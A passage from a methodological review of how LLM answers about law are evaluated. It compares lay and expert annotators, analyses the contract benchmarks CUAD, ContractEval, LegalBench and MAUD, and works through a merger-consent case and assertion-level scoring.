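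The tradeoff is that many passages get no label. Across all passages, the crowd workers produced a correct accepted label about 79% of the time and the law students about 82%. The crowd workers may also have failed to agree among themselves on different passages than the law students did, in which case the 98% and 99% figures cover slightly different sets of passages.

Asking more people rarely produces agreement. Qiu and colleagues sent 100 rejected passages back to the crowd for up to two more rounds, and only three reached the required agreement. Rejected passages were about 15% longer than accepted ones, and some are unclear. One says that a group health plan "is responsible for some of the information" provided through another plan's website. The law students also failed to agree on 17% of labels, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the text.

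### Two raters and an official answer

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) comes closer to the task of scoring generated answers. It uses questions about fire-safety regulations that the public sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's replies as reference answers. Two of the researchers, who work in data science, marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect using the official reply and the relevant regulations. Their kappa was 0.88, and the paper concludes that this setup allows reliable evaluation without specialized legal expertise.

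That kappa measures only consistency, since two people using the same answer key will agree even where the key is out of date. Chae and colleagues report no check by a legal expert or a fire officer. The raters agreed with an LLM judge on 88.3% of answers, but the judge used the same official replies.

One disputed answer shows what an independent check might have found. The question was whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp needs no fire detectors. According to the official reply, the ramp may fall under an exemption for places open to outside air, and the asker should check the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o instead listed eight kinds of exempt place, including bathrooms and rooms with ceilings at least 20 metres high, as if they were all found on a ramp. The LLM judge rejected this answer, but the raters accepted it. The list includes the right exemption but omits both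 the uncertainty about whether it applies and the advice to ask the fire station. Someone who knows how fire stations apply the exemption could judge whether these omissions make the answer unsafe.

In another case, the raters rejected an answer that told a military unit to consult the fire authorities, because the official reply had named the Ministry of National Defense. The paper's commentary describes the rejected advice as functionally equivalent. An official reply gives raters the expert's conclusion, but they still have to judge which departures from it matter.

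Qiu's crowd workers and Chae's raters shared two advantages. The text they were given usually contained the answer, and the categories seemed to use ordinary language. Qiu's workers had also passed a test, and Chae's raters had built the benchmark themselves. Qiu and colleagues discarded the unclear items.

### When the supplied text is not enough

One person asked the fire agency whether a corridor open to the air counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but takes its definition of floor area from a separate building decree, so even a careful reader can't answer the question from the fire-safety decree alone. Chae's raters could answer it because they had the relevant documents.

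Short passages can create the same problem. Qiu and colleagues point out that a passage may depend on a definition at the start of the policy, which their labellers never saw, or on a consent request that appears only in the app. Splitting the policy into passages made the crowd more accurate, but it can also remove text needed to answer the question. Someone who knows the area should therefore check that the supplied text is complete before lay evaluators start work.

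### Ordinary words with legal meanings

Familiar words with special legal meanings may be riskier than obvious jargon, because a lay evaluator has no reason to look them up. In Korea, for example, a floor with windows still counts as "windowless" if its qualifying openings cover no more than one thirtieth of the floor area.

"Sharing" causes similar trouble in privacy policies. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites’ Privacy Policies*, put nine questions about each of 26 policies to ten crowd workers and five graduate students with a background in law and public policy. Both groups had the whole policy. The table gives the number of policies on which at least 80% of a group chose the same answer:

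| Question | Graduate students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the site collect contact information?** | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| **Does it collect location data?** | 22 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| **Does it share contact information?** | 9 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| **Does it share financial information?** | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| **Does it share location data?** | 21 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| **All nine questions** | 180 of 234 | 131 of 234 |

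When each group agreed internally, the two groups nearly always gave the same answer. The *Corrigendum for "Crowdsourcing Annotations for Websites' Privacy Policies"* reports crowd accuracy of 92% to 98%, depending on how much agreement the researchers require. It also notes that the original analysis left out some policy-question pairs, so the counts in the table may be slightly off.

Neither the students nor the crowd workers could agree about the sharing of financial information, which suggests that the policies were vague. For location data, the students agreed on 21 policies, and judged that 20 of those were unclear or didn't address the matter. Most groups of crowd workers reached no agreement. Recognizing that a document doesn't answer a question may be a skill that training improves. But the sharing questions had more answer options, such as sharing only to deliver a purchase, and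 that alone would lower agreement.

Legal experts may read these clauses differently from both groups. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues compared privacy experts with law and policy graduate students and crowd workers. All three groups agreed on the meaning of some statements about collecting and deleting data. On data sharing, people disagreed within each group, and the experts disagreed with both the students and the crowd workers. The comparison covered only six policies, according to *Analyzing Privacy Policies at Scale* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2018).

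Matching a law student's label on data sharing doesn't guarantee that an expert would agree, which weakens the case for relying on the crowd workers in Calpric. The law students who made Calpric's reference labels also disagreed among themselves. *Taking disagreements into consideration* examines how different ways of combining their labels affect automatic classifiers.

Some legal categories have no everyday equivalent. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four upper-year law students sorted paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by their style of reasoning. "Formal" reasoning treats the law as a closed system of rules, and "grand" reasoning also considers political, social and economic effects. A third label covered everything else. The students had written definitions but still needed weeks of practice to label consistently, and even then their agreement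 (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.63.

### What training and screening can do

Despite years of legal education, those students did not apply the two categories consistently at first. They improved by labelling opinions every week, discussing the paragraphs they disagreed on and revising their instructions. Agreement rose after they added a chart that broke the decision into a series of simpler questions. No lay people took part, so we don't know whether they could have learned the task as quickly.

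Political science offers some evidence that clear instructions matter. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among three PhD students rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, although practice may have helped because they were labelling the same texts a second time. Across 14 tasks, 165 crowd workers agreed with the PhD students less than the PhD students agreed with one another. Both groups had the same written rules, so rules alone may not close the gap.

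Screening mainly removes careless people. Qiu and colleagues required a good record on earlier tasks and a passing score on a test of the labelling instructions. They also asked workers whether they had paid attention, and paid them regardless of their answer. About 63% of the labels from workers who admitted not paying attention were wrong. In a trial of different pay rates, agreement was 32% below $1 an hour, 76% at $5.20 and 77% at $13. Higher pay evidently made workers more attentive up to a point, but it couldn't give them knowledge of what "sharing" means in California's privacy law.

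A screening test for evaluators should include the kinds of error they will have to find in legal answers, because someone who notices that an answer contradicts the contract may still miss that a familiar word has a special legal meaning. Evaluators need less preparation for simple questions. Most of the crowd workers in Wilson's study had no legal training and labelled only one privacy policy, yet they agreed almost perfectly on whether sites collect contact information.

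### What to do with unclear items

Discarding unclear passages does little harm if the purpose is to collect clean examples for training a classifier. It can badly distort a comparison of chatbots, because users ask about unclear clauses too. Suppose that a fifth of the questions are unclear:

| | Correct on clear questions | Correct on unclear questions | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
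| **System A** | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| **System B** | 93% | 80% | 90.4% |

Researchers who drop the unclear questions would rank System A first, although System B is better overall. If they send those questions to a lawyer instead, they keep the right order and still save most of the lawyer's time. At the crowd's acceptance rate in Calpric, a lawyer would have to review about 19 of every 100 labels. The lawyer should also review a random sample of the accepted labels, because lay evaluators who all misread a clause in the same way will not flag it as unclear.

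If no lawyer is available, or the law itself is unsettled, researchers can report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous item one way and then the other. For System A, counting all the unclear answers as wrong gives 76%, and counting them as correct gives 96%. The true figure of 88% falls within this range, but System B's range would be 74.4% to 94.4%, so researchers couldn't tell which system is better.

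### When the lay reader is the authority

Lay readers are the right people to ask about what the public understands. Qiu and colleagues argue that ordinary people's reading of a privacy policy matters because companies use it to obtain consent. Under Canadian privacy law, consent is valid only if one can reasonably expect the people concerned to understand what they are agreeing to. If eight out of ten users think a policy forbids sharing their data, their answers are good evidence of how users understand it but weak evidence of what it legally permits. Reidenberg and colleagues suggest that a policy could be legally unfair and deceptive if users' understanding of it differs from what it permits.

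People's own reports of how well they understood a text are a poor measure of their understanding. In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues highlighted the paragraphs most relevant to each question. Without highlighting, 97% of participants said afterwards that they found legal texts difficult or very difficult. With highlighting, the answers centred on neutral. Accuracy barely changed, at 98.1% without highlighting, 98.1% with five highlighted paragraphs and 96.6% with ten. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement, since the researchers counted only answers on which at least 80% of a group agreed, and nearly all of these were correct even without highlighting. The group without highlighting had also taken part at a different time.

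A comprehension test checks whether people can use what they have read. Under the services contract, for example, invoices fall due after 45 days and the supplier may suspend services over late payment. A lawyer first confirms that the generated answer is correct and decides what a client needs to learn from it. Readers are then told that it is day 50 and the invoice is unpaid, and they have to say what the supplier can do. Someone who replies "45 days" has remembered the deadline but missed that the supplier may now suspend services.

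Some people would guess correctly without reading the chatbot's answer, so a second group should take the test without seeing it. If 85% of readers and 40% of non-readers get the question right, the answer probably taught people something. If 80% of non-readers get it right, 85% among readers is little evidence of that. Researchers can compare two chatbots by giving each one's answer to a different group of readers.

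A lawyer has to check the answers first because people can fully understand an answer that is wrong, such as the New York chatbot's reply about rental assistance. The participants also need to resemble the intended readers. Qiu and colleagues note that they can't use their labels to learn how children would interpret a privacy policy, because children may not work on the crowdsourcing platform. Law students would be a poor choice for testing whether tenants understand an answer about eviction.

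## What do CUAD and other contract benchmarks measure?

Law students and lawyers have marked the important clauses in hundreds of commercial contracts and published the results. Researchers use these as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers for comparing language models. A lay evaluator who doesn't know much law can use the known answers to check whether a model found the right clause. But the benchmarks cover much less than a lawyer's review of a contract, and each tests something slightly different. None of them involved lay evaluators.

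### Labelling 510 contracts

The best-known contract benchmark is the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), from The Atticus Project, a nonprofit organization of legal experts (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *CUAD*, 2021). It contains 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as supply, franchise and licence agreements. They range from a few pages to more than 100. Filed contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most, so good results on them may not carry over to, say, a tenancy agreement.

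The project chose 41 clause types that lawyers look for in deals such as company takeovers, and phrased nearly all of them as questions. Some questions ask for a fact, such as which state's law governs the contract. Others ask whether a certain term exists, such as a ban on competing with the other party. Annotators marked every passage that answers a question, and each of these annotations is called a *span label*. A question gets no label if the contract has no relevant passage. CUAD has 13,101 span labels. Together they cover about 10% of the average contract, so the passages for one clause type make up about 0.25% on average.

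*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example for the clause type "Renewal Term". The question is "What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?" The span label is a sentence under which the agreement "shall automatically renew for consecutive periods of two (2) years each".

Law students did most of the labelling. Each first spent 70 to 100 hours on training, which included videos and workshops by experienced lawyers, quizzes and practice contracts. They also had more than 100 pages of written rules. After labelling the contracts, they searched for keywords to find clauses they had missed, then went through lists of the passages for each clause type and flagged any that looked wrong. Experienced lawyers reviewed these lists, answered the students' questions and settled doubtful cases with them. Finally, the contract review program eBrevia suggested passages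 that nobody had labelled. Lawyers and students added the correct ones and repeated this step until nearly all the remaining suggestions were wrong.

This procedure should catch most clauses with standard wording, but the students and the software may both overlook an oddly worded one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed before the review, so readers have to judge the quality of the labels from the procedure and later checks.

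CUAD's creators value the annotation work at more than $2 million, assuming that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages four times, at 5 to 10 minutes a page and $500 an hour. Those figures give between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. Volunteers did the annotation, so nobody paid this amount. The labels are free, but only part of The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) (Commercial Contracts) Labeling Handbook* (2021) is. A lay evaluator who wants to know why a borderline passage has a label may need to buy the full version.

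### What counts as finding a clause

CUAD's scoring rule compares the set of words in the passage a system returns, $A$, with the set of words in the span label, $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that the returned passage and the label share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The system has found the clause if the similarity is at least 0.5. The names of the parties are often very short, so for these it is also enough if the returned passage contains the label.

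Hendrycks and colleagues then measured *precision* at a fixed level of *recall*. Recall is the share of labelled passages that a system finds, and precision is, roughly, the share of its output that is relevant. Each system gave every passage a confidence score, and the researchers lowered the cutoff until the system had found 80% of the labelled passages, then calculated its precision. Fixing recall at a high level suits contract review, where missing a clause is usually worse than reading an irrelevant one. The best system in 2021 had a precision of 44% at that level, so for every 100 labelled passages it would find 80 and return about 100 irrelevant ones. A model from 2018 had a precision of 8.2%, so it would return almost 900 irrelevant passages to find the same 80.

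Precision doesn't quite measure how much a reviewer has to read, because the official count credits each labelled clause only once, however many overlapping passages match it. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, re-scored an older public model and found a precision of 8.2%, even though 20.3% of the passages the model returned matched a label.

ContractEval uses CUAD's test contracts but changes the task to suit LLMs. The model receives a whole contract and one question, and must return the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". An answer to a question with a labelled clause is correct only if it includes the entire labelled passage, whatever else it includes. The two rules can give opposite results for the renewal clause, whose label has 16 different words:

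| Text that the system returns | Jaccard similarity | CUAD's rule | ContractEval's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence without its first six words | 0.69 | Found | Missed |
| Only "two (2) years" | 0.19 | Missed | Missed |
| The whole sentence and a neighbouring one with 20 new words | 0.44 | Missed | Found |
| The whole sentence, but with "three (3)" in place of "two (2)" | 0.78 | Found | Missed |

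The second row answers the question well but fails under both rules. The last row gives the wrong renewal period but passes CUAD's rule. This didn't matter in 2021, when the systems could only copy text from the contract, but an LLM writes its own answer and can change a number.

ContractEval's rule has a larger loophole, which would let a program that returned the whole contract for every question beat all 19 models in *ContractEval* on F2. By Tekin's count, CUAD's test set has 4,182 questions, of which only 1,244 have a labelled answer. The program would be correct on all 1,244 and wrong on the other 2,938, so its recall would be 100% and its precision 30%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, would be 0.459, and its F2, which gives recall more weight, would be 0.679. The highest scores among the models were 0.644 for F1 and 0.678 for F2, both from GPT 4.1 mini.

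The benchmark also reports average Jaccard similarity, which would expose the trick, so researchers should read the scores together. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower F1 than GPT 4.1 mini (0.497) but the highest Jaccard similarity (0.506). It wrongly replied "no related clause" to 1% of the questions that had one, compared with 7% for GPT 4.1 mini. A law firm that worries most about missed clauses might reasonably prefer Gemini.

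### Noticing that a clause is absent

CUAD's empty labels may save a lay evaluator even more work than its span labels. An evaluator can check a passage that a model has quoted by reading only that passage. Without an empty label, an evaluator checking a reply that the contract has no cap on liability would have to read the whole contract and recognize a cap in any wording.

However, for most clause types, the test set is a poor measure of how well systems recognize that a clause is absent. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 test contracts with the clause and at least 30 without. Every test contract names its parties, and none restricts price changes. Only 19 contracts lack a governing-law clause. The older model correctly returned nothing for all 19, but its true error rate on such contracts could still be as high as 17%. Across all clause types, it returned at least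 one passage for 45% of the questions with no labelled answer.

### Questions about a single clause

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 162 legal tasks, 38 of which come from CUAD's 41 clause types. For each of these tasks, the researchers took the clauses labeled with that type and added an equal number of random clauses from other types. The model sees one clause at a time and answers yes or no, so it no longer has to search a long contract, decide where the relevant passage begins and ends, or notice that a clause is absent.

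The equal split makes scores much higher than they would be on a real contract. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of audit clauses and wrongly accepts 10% of other clauses. On the balanced test, 90% of the clauses it accepts are about audits. In a contract with 400 passages, one of them about audits, it would accept about 40 irrelevant passages, and only about 2% of the passages it accepts would be about audits.

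Taking clauses out of their contracts can also leave them with labels that don't fit the question. LegalBench's audit question is whether the clause gives a party the right to audit the other's books, records or premises. One clause labelled "yes" states only that an independent public accountant must conduct all audits under that section. By itself, it doesn't give anyone the right to an audit, which is presumably in a neighbouring sentence. CUAD's annotators had good reason to mark the clause, because a lawyer reviewing audit rights would want to read it. But a careful lay evaluator who took the question literally would answer no, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

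The example for liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for a breach, has the same problem. The question is whether the clause awards them, and the answer given is again "yes". But the clause only records an agreement that the contract's liquidated damages provision is not an adequate remedy for most other breaches. A span label marks text relevant to a question, and that text doesn't always make the answer "yes".

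### Questions about what the terms provide

Lawyers usually review a contract in two steps, first finding the key clauses and then interpreting them. CUAD covers the first step, and MAUD, the dataset of merger agreements, covers the second. Wang and colleagues took MAUD's 92 questions from an American Bar Association study of merger terms, for which the association had appointed a mergers lawyer to write the questions. The model receives the relevant text from one of 152 agreements and picks an answer from a fixed list.

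Several questions are about the definition of a "material adverse effect", which is harm to the target company serious enough to let the buyer withdraw. One asks whether the definition covers events that "would" reasonably be expected to cause such harm, or events that "could". "Could" is easier to satisfy, so it generally favours the buyer. Many people would miss the difference on their own, but a lay evaluator who has read the question can see which word the definition uses.

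Labelling MAUD took more than 10,000 hours. Students worked in teams of three and had to agree on each answer or ask an experienced mergers lawyer. Some answers occurred in fewer than three agreements, so legal experts edited existing clauses to create more examples. Wang and colleagues used the edited clauses to develop models but left them out of the final test. MAUD scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle the most unusual terms, which are often the ones a client most needs to hear about.

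The Atticus Project's next dataset deals with drafting. Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025), in *ACORD*, collected more than 126,000 pairs of a search query and a clause, with ratings from one to five stars for how relevant the clause is as a model for a new contract. The table compares what the four benchmarks about existing contracts require:

| Benchmark | What the model sees | What it has to return | What it doesn't have to do |
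|---|---|---|---|
| **CUAD** | A whole contract | Every relevant passage, if there is one | Explain the clause |
| **ContractEval** | A whole contract | The relevant sentences or "no related clause" | Explain the clause, or leave out irrelevant text to get a good F1 |
| **LegalBench (CUAD tasks)** | One clause | Yes or no | Search, or notice that a clause is absent |
| **MAUD** | The relevant text | An answer from a list | Search, or work out which details matter |

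### How reliable the labels are

The strongest criticism of CUAD comes from Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021), who considered it for *LexGLUE*, their collection of legal benchmarks, but left it out. They objected that CUAD treats short answers, such as a company name, the same way as paragraph-length answers, although the two seem to need different models and different scoring. They also found the labels inconsistent. The label for a party to a contract may be a company's name, a role such as "Franchisee", a whole phrase defining "the Publishers", or a blank where the company had removed the name before filing.

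Chalkidis and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the task, without unanswerable questions or very long answers. Their models scored only about 10% to 20% on a measure of word overlap. The researchers blamed the labels and the small amount of data, but the models were probably a large part of the problem. Four years later, in *ContractEval*, which used the same labels, GPT 4.1 mini had an F1 of around 0.9 on parties and governing law, but close to zero on some rarer clause types, such as uncapped liability. The scoring rules differ, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear, but the labels can't have been too noisy for a model to do well on the common types.

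Inconsistent labels are still a problem for automatic scoring. If the label is "Franchisee" and the model gives the franchisee's correct name, the two have no words in common. A lay evaluator with the contract open could see that both refer to the same company. The CUAD team does not seem to have published a reply to the criticism, and there is no sign of a relabelled version.

Missing labels are harder for a lay evaluator to handle. *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT* (2024) reports that a manual check of some CUAD contracts found that labels for termination-related clauses often left out relevant passages. The paper doesn't give a count, so we can't tell how common this is across the dataset. If a model finds one of the omitted passages, an evaluator who follows the labels will mark a correct answer as wrong.

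*LegalHalluLens* (2026), which tests whether models such as GPT-5.2 invent contract terms, treats CUAD as a "complete ground-truth oracle". That relies too heavily on CUAD's labels, especially the empty ones. When a model quotes a real passage that has no label, a lay evaluator should refer the answer to a lawyer instead of marking it wrong.

### What current models score

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for ten large models, including two that Thomson Reuters helped to develop. Average scores on LegalBench ranged from 77% to 84%, with GPT 5.4 at 82.3% and Kimi K3 at 83.3%. On a separate group of contract tasks, scores ranged from 68% to 77%, and Kimi K3 scored highest. These are averages over many tasks, so they don't show how often the models find CUAD's clauses.

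*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction directly, on 24 new contracts that lawyers had labelled. Models had to fill in 26 fields, such as the governing law and the payment term, and quote the supporting text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.820, Claude Opus 4.6 0.817 and GPT-5.4 0.779. A small specialized model from Onit, the company that ran the study, scored 0.842. The study used few contracts and gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

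The study also did little to test whether models notice absent terms. The researchers chose contracts in which a preliminary search had found at least 22 of the 26 fields. About 81% of the fields had a labelled answer, compared with 30% of the questions in CUAD's test set.

Answers naming the parties, the contract or the governing law had to match the expected text exactly, so a harmless difference in wording could count as an error. An F1 of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were legally wrong. Most of the models, including Onit's, did worst on the length of the renewal term and the frequency of payments. Lincoln and colleagues suspect that those fields are ambiguous. A lay evaluator could separate harmless mismatches from real errors fairly cheaply, and ask a lawyer about the ambiguous fields.

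### Where a clause is and what it means

Hendrycks and colleagues designed CUAD to test finding clauses. They distinguish this from what they call counselling, in which an experienced lawyer explains what a clause means for a client's business and how to deal with the risk. CUAD also includes short answers to some questions, such as whether a party's liability is uncapped, but their experiments test only whether a system finds the right passages. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) notes that CUAD's labels identify a clause's legal topic but not how much money or what decision depends on it.

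One LegalBench example shows how much this leaves out. The "Anti-Assignment" question is whether a party needs the other's consent, or must give notice, to transfer the contract to someone else. The clause requires written consent, which the other party may refuse at its reasonable business discretion. But neither party needs consent to transfer the contract to an affiliate, to the surviving company in a merger, or to a buyer of nearly all its assets.

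The answer is "yes", with or without the exceptions. For a company that hopes to be taken over, the exceptions are the most important part of the clause, because they could let the contract pass to the new owner without anyone's permission. The other party could then end up in business with a competitor. A model that answered "you will need consent" would give both companies bad advice, even though it had found the right clause.

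A lay evaluator can still rely on the legal work of the experts who chose the clause types, wrote the rules and reviewed the labels. None of it has to be repeated to test a new model on the same contracts. The evaluator only has to compare the passage the model returns with the one the annotators marked. This works for the 510 contracts and 41 clause types already labeled, but a new contract or question needs new labels.

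## Can contract benchmark labels score a generated answer?

Although chatbots answer in their own words instead of marking passages in a contract, a lay evaluator can use CUAD's labels to check whether the contract contains a clause, where it is, and whether the chatbot quoted it accurately. The labels are much less useful for judging what the clause means for the person who asked. The evidence comes from contract benchmarks and court rulings, and what it implies for lay evaluators is mostly inference.

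### From a marked passage to a written answer

*LegalBench-RAG* (2024) turns CUAD's annotations into questions for testing search systems. Each question describes a contract and asks about one type of clause. The answer key is a file name and the position of each passage the annotators marked. *GANDR* (2026) uses these questions to test systems that write whole answers.

An answer key built from existing annotations can't show whether a chatbot notices that a clause is absent, because every question starts from a clause that annotators marked in the contract. A chatbot that always said "yes" when asked whether a contract contained a certain clause would nearly always be right.

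*The Hidden Structure* (2025) requires a model to answer yes or no and, if yes, to quote the clause. The quotation has to match CUAD's label word for word, so a model that leaves off the last word of the right clause scores zero, just as it would for quoting the wrong clause. A correct paraphrase also fails. A lay evaluator would be fairer, since anyone can see that "renews every two years" is a reasonable summary of a clause that renews a contract "for consecutive periods of two (2) years each".

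| What the evaluator wants to know | Does the label settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the contract contain this kind of clause? | Yes if there is a label, less surely if there is none |
| Where is the clause? | Yes |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Yes |
| Is the paraphrase faithful? | Partly, because the evaluator still has to judge the wording |
| Does another clause make an exception? | Only if the annotators marked that clause too |
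| What do the contract's defined terms mean? | Seldom |
| What is the clause's legal effect? | No |
| What should the client do? | No |

Checking a paraphrase mostly takes careful reading. *LegalHalluLens* puts 27 of CUAD's 41 clause types in a group where the main risks are changing the strength of a duty, such as turning "may" into "must", and dropping a condition. For example, one distribution agreement in CUAD renews for six months only if the distributor buys at least $45,420 worth of products. The marked sentence includes this condition, so a lay evaluator can see that "it renews for six months" leaves it out.

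Sometimes the marked sentence doesn't contain the answer. Another CUAD contract amends an earlier distribution agreement, and its governing-law label marks a sentence under which the amendment is governed by the same law as that agreement. If a chatbot named a state, the evaluator would need the earlier agreement to check the answer.

A label can also cover more than an answer needs. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian case law, notes that many court decisions may be relevant to a question, but a few of them can be enough for a sound answer. The same is probably true of contracts, so a lay evaluator shouldn't reject an answer just because it leaves out one of several marked passages.

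Even an accurate quotation from a contract may be unclear. In *Generating Clarification Questions for Disambiguating Contracts* (2024), four people at a large IT company sorted 1,000 random sentences from CUAD contracts into ambiguous and unambiguous, and marked 524 as ambiguous. None had a legal role, but all had spent more than five years carrying out projects based on contracts. No lawyers sorted the sentences for comparison, and some of the sentences might be clear to someone who had read the contract's definitions. Still, people who work with contracts evidently don't find contracts easy to interpret one sentence at a time.

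### Does a merger need the other party's consent?

Suppose a contract forbids either party to assign (transfer) it to someone else without the other's written consent. One party, a company, plans a merger and asks a chatbot whether it needs that consent. The chatbot says yes and quotes the clause. A lay evaluator would probably approve the answer, because the quotation is accurate and the benchmark label marks the same passage. The answer may still be wrong, because whether the company needs consent depends on the type of merger and the law that applies.

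A Delaware judge ruled on a clause like this in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (Parsons, 2013). In 2007 the drug company Roche bought BioVeris, which owned patents on a technology for medical tests, through a merger. Two related companies, known together as Meso, claimed rights to some of the technology. Under a 2003 agreement, no party could assign rights "by operation of law or otherwise" without the other parties' written consent. Meso argued that the merger had assigned rights without that consent.

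Roche had used a *reverse triangular merger*, in which the buyer sets up a subsidiary that merges into the target company and disappears, while the target survives under new ownership. Parsons held that BioVeris hadn't assigned anything, because it was still the same company with the same rights. Meso could have negotiated a clause about changes of control, but had only negotiated one about assignment.

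In a *forward triangular merger*, the target merges into the buyer's subsidiary and ceases to exist. Its contracts then pass to the subsidiary automatically, so a ban on assignment by operation of law is more likely to apply. Even then, consent isn't always necessary. Parsons discusses two earlier Delaware cases where courts found the contracts ambiguous and allowed forward mergers without consent, partly because the other parties hadn't been harmed.

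A federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a reverse triangular merger in *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991). According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), that court held that federal copyright law required the licensor's consent to the transfer of a software licence. Parsons declined to follow it. Under Delaware law, buying a company's shares doesn't by itself assign the company's contracts, and Parsons saw no reason to treat a reverse triangular merger differently.

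Patent and copyright licences can be stricter in forward mergers too. Bloomberg Law's *The Effect of Mergers on Licenses* explains that rulings from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, require the licensor's consent. This applies even when there is no outside buyer. One such appeal, *Cincom Systems, Inc. v. Novelis Corp* (FindLaw), was about a software licence that had moved between companies during an internal restructuring.

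| Type of merger | Contract and court | Was consent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| **Reverse triangular** | Agreement covering patent rights, Delaware, 2013 | No |
| **Reverse triangular** | Software licence, federal court in California, 1991 | Yes |
| **Forward triangular** | Partnership and insurance agreements, Delaware, 1993 and 2002 | No, given the ambiguity and lack of harm |
| **Forward** | Patent and copyright licences, Sixth Circuit | Yes |

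The chatbot's "yes" is therefore right in two rows and wrong in the other two. A better answer would ask how the companies plan to merge, what the contract covers and which law governs it. A lay evaluator relying on the label might mark that answer down as evasive, and might also accept a "yes" that is wrong.

The parties in *Meso Scale* also disagreed about whether "rights ... under this Agreement" included the patents or only rights the agreement itself created. Parsons found Meso's broader reading reasonable after considering the structure of the whole agreement, one of twelve the companies had signed together. A label that marked only the assignment clause would leave out that context.

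A lawyer could not always have given a confident score either. In 2011, at an earlier stage of the case, Parsons had found it plausible that the clause covered some mergers and let the claim go ahead, so a lawyer scoring the chatbot's answer in 2012 would have had good reason to call the question unsettled.

CUAD labels change-of-control clauses separately, and a lay evaluator should check that label before scoring an answer about a merger. If the contract requires consent for any change of control, the answer may be straightforward. If it only restricts assignment, the evaluator should pass the answer to a lawyer.

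### Scoring one assertion at a time

A long answer usually mixes assertions that a lay evaluator can check with others that need a lawyer. LeMAJ, a method by Enguehard and colleagues, separates them and imitates how lawyers review an answer. For example, one lawyer the researchers interviewed checks that an answer includes all five exceptions if the contract has five.

An LLM splits the answer and tags each assertion. *Correct* means accurate and relevant, *incorrect* means wrong or invented, and *irrelevant* means accurate but no help with the question. The LLM also adds important points that the answer omitted and tags them *missing*. If $C$, $I$, $R$ and $M$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing assertions, the scores are

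$$\text{correctness} = \frac{C}{C+I} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+R} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the overall score for relevance. The answer about payment terms, with two correct assertions, one irrelevant one and one missing one, scores 1 for correctness and 2/3 for precision, recall and F1. If the chatbot had written 30 days instead of 45, one of the correct assertions would have been incorrect, and all four scores would have been 1/2.

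An answer can score high on correctness while omitting a great deal. On contracts from Robin AI, the company where several of the researchers work, experts tagged 901 assertions as correct, 24 as incorrect, 362 as irrelevant and 857 as missing. Correctness was therefore 97%, but recall was only 51%. A lay evaluator who looked only for false statements would conclude that the answers were nearly perfect, although the experts judged that almost half of the necessary points were missing.

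The scores also give every assertion the same weight. Suppose a chatbot writes that a contract restricts assignment, that consent must be in writing, and that a reverse triangular merger needs consent. If the Delaware ruling applies, the third assertion is wrong and correctness is 2/3. A lay evaluator who accepted all three would score it 1. Even 2/3 overstates the answer's quality, because the wrong assertion is the one that answers the user's question.

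### How much splitting helps experts agree

Enguehard and colleagues tested whether experts score answers more consistently when the answers are split into assertions. They used 150 questions about 12 contracts, and the examples they print use CUAD's wording, such as "Highlight the parts (if any) of this contract related to" a clause type. Hendrycks and colleagues designed that format for systems that return a passage or nothing, but in this test an LLM replied in sentences. Two legal experts scored the answers on a five-point scale and also by tagging assertions.

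| | Agreement with the five-point scale | Agreement with assertions tagged separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| **Relevance** | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The figures appear to be the share of answers to which the experts gave the same score, without a correction for chance. For example, the 0.579 for one contract type with 19 answers is 11 out of 19. Chance agreement on correctness was probably high, because typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct.

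Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring rule. On the five-point scale, one expert can call an answer "completely correct" and another "mostly correct". With separate tags, any answer without an incorrect assertion gets full marks for correctness, so small differences of opinion no longer affect the score.

Because errors were so rare, the researchers wrote 20 faulty or partly faulty answers by hand and added them to the test of LeMAJ's automatic scores. On this enlarged set, the automatic correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.26 on Robin AI's contracts. The added errors probably explain much of the difference, since a correlation is hard to detect when nearly every answer gets full marks. The figures for agreement between experts cover only the original 150 answers, so they are little evidence of whether experts agree on errors.

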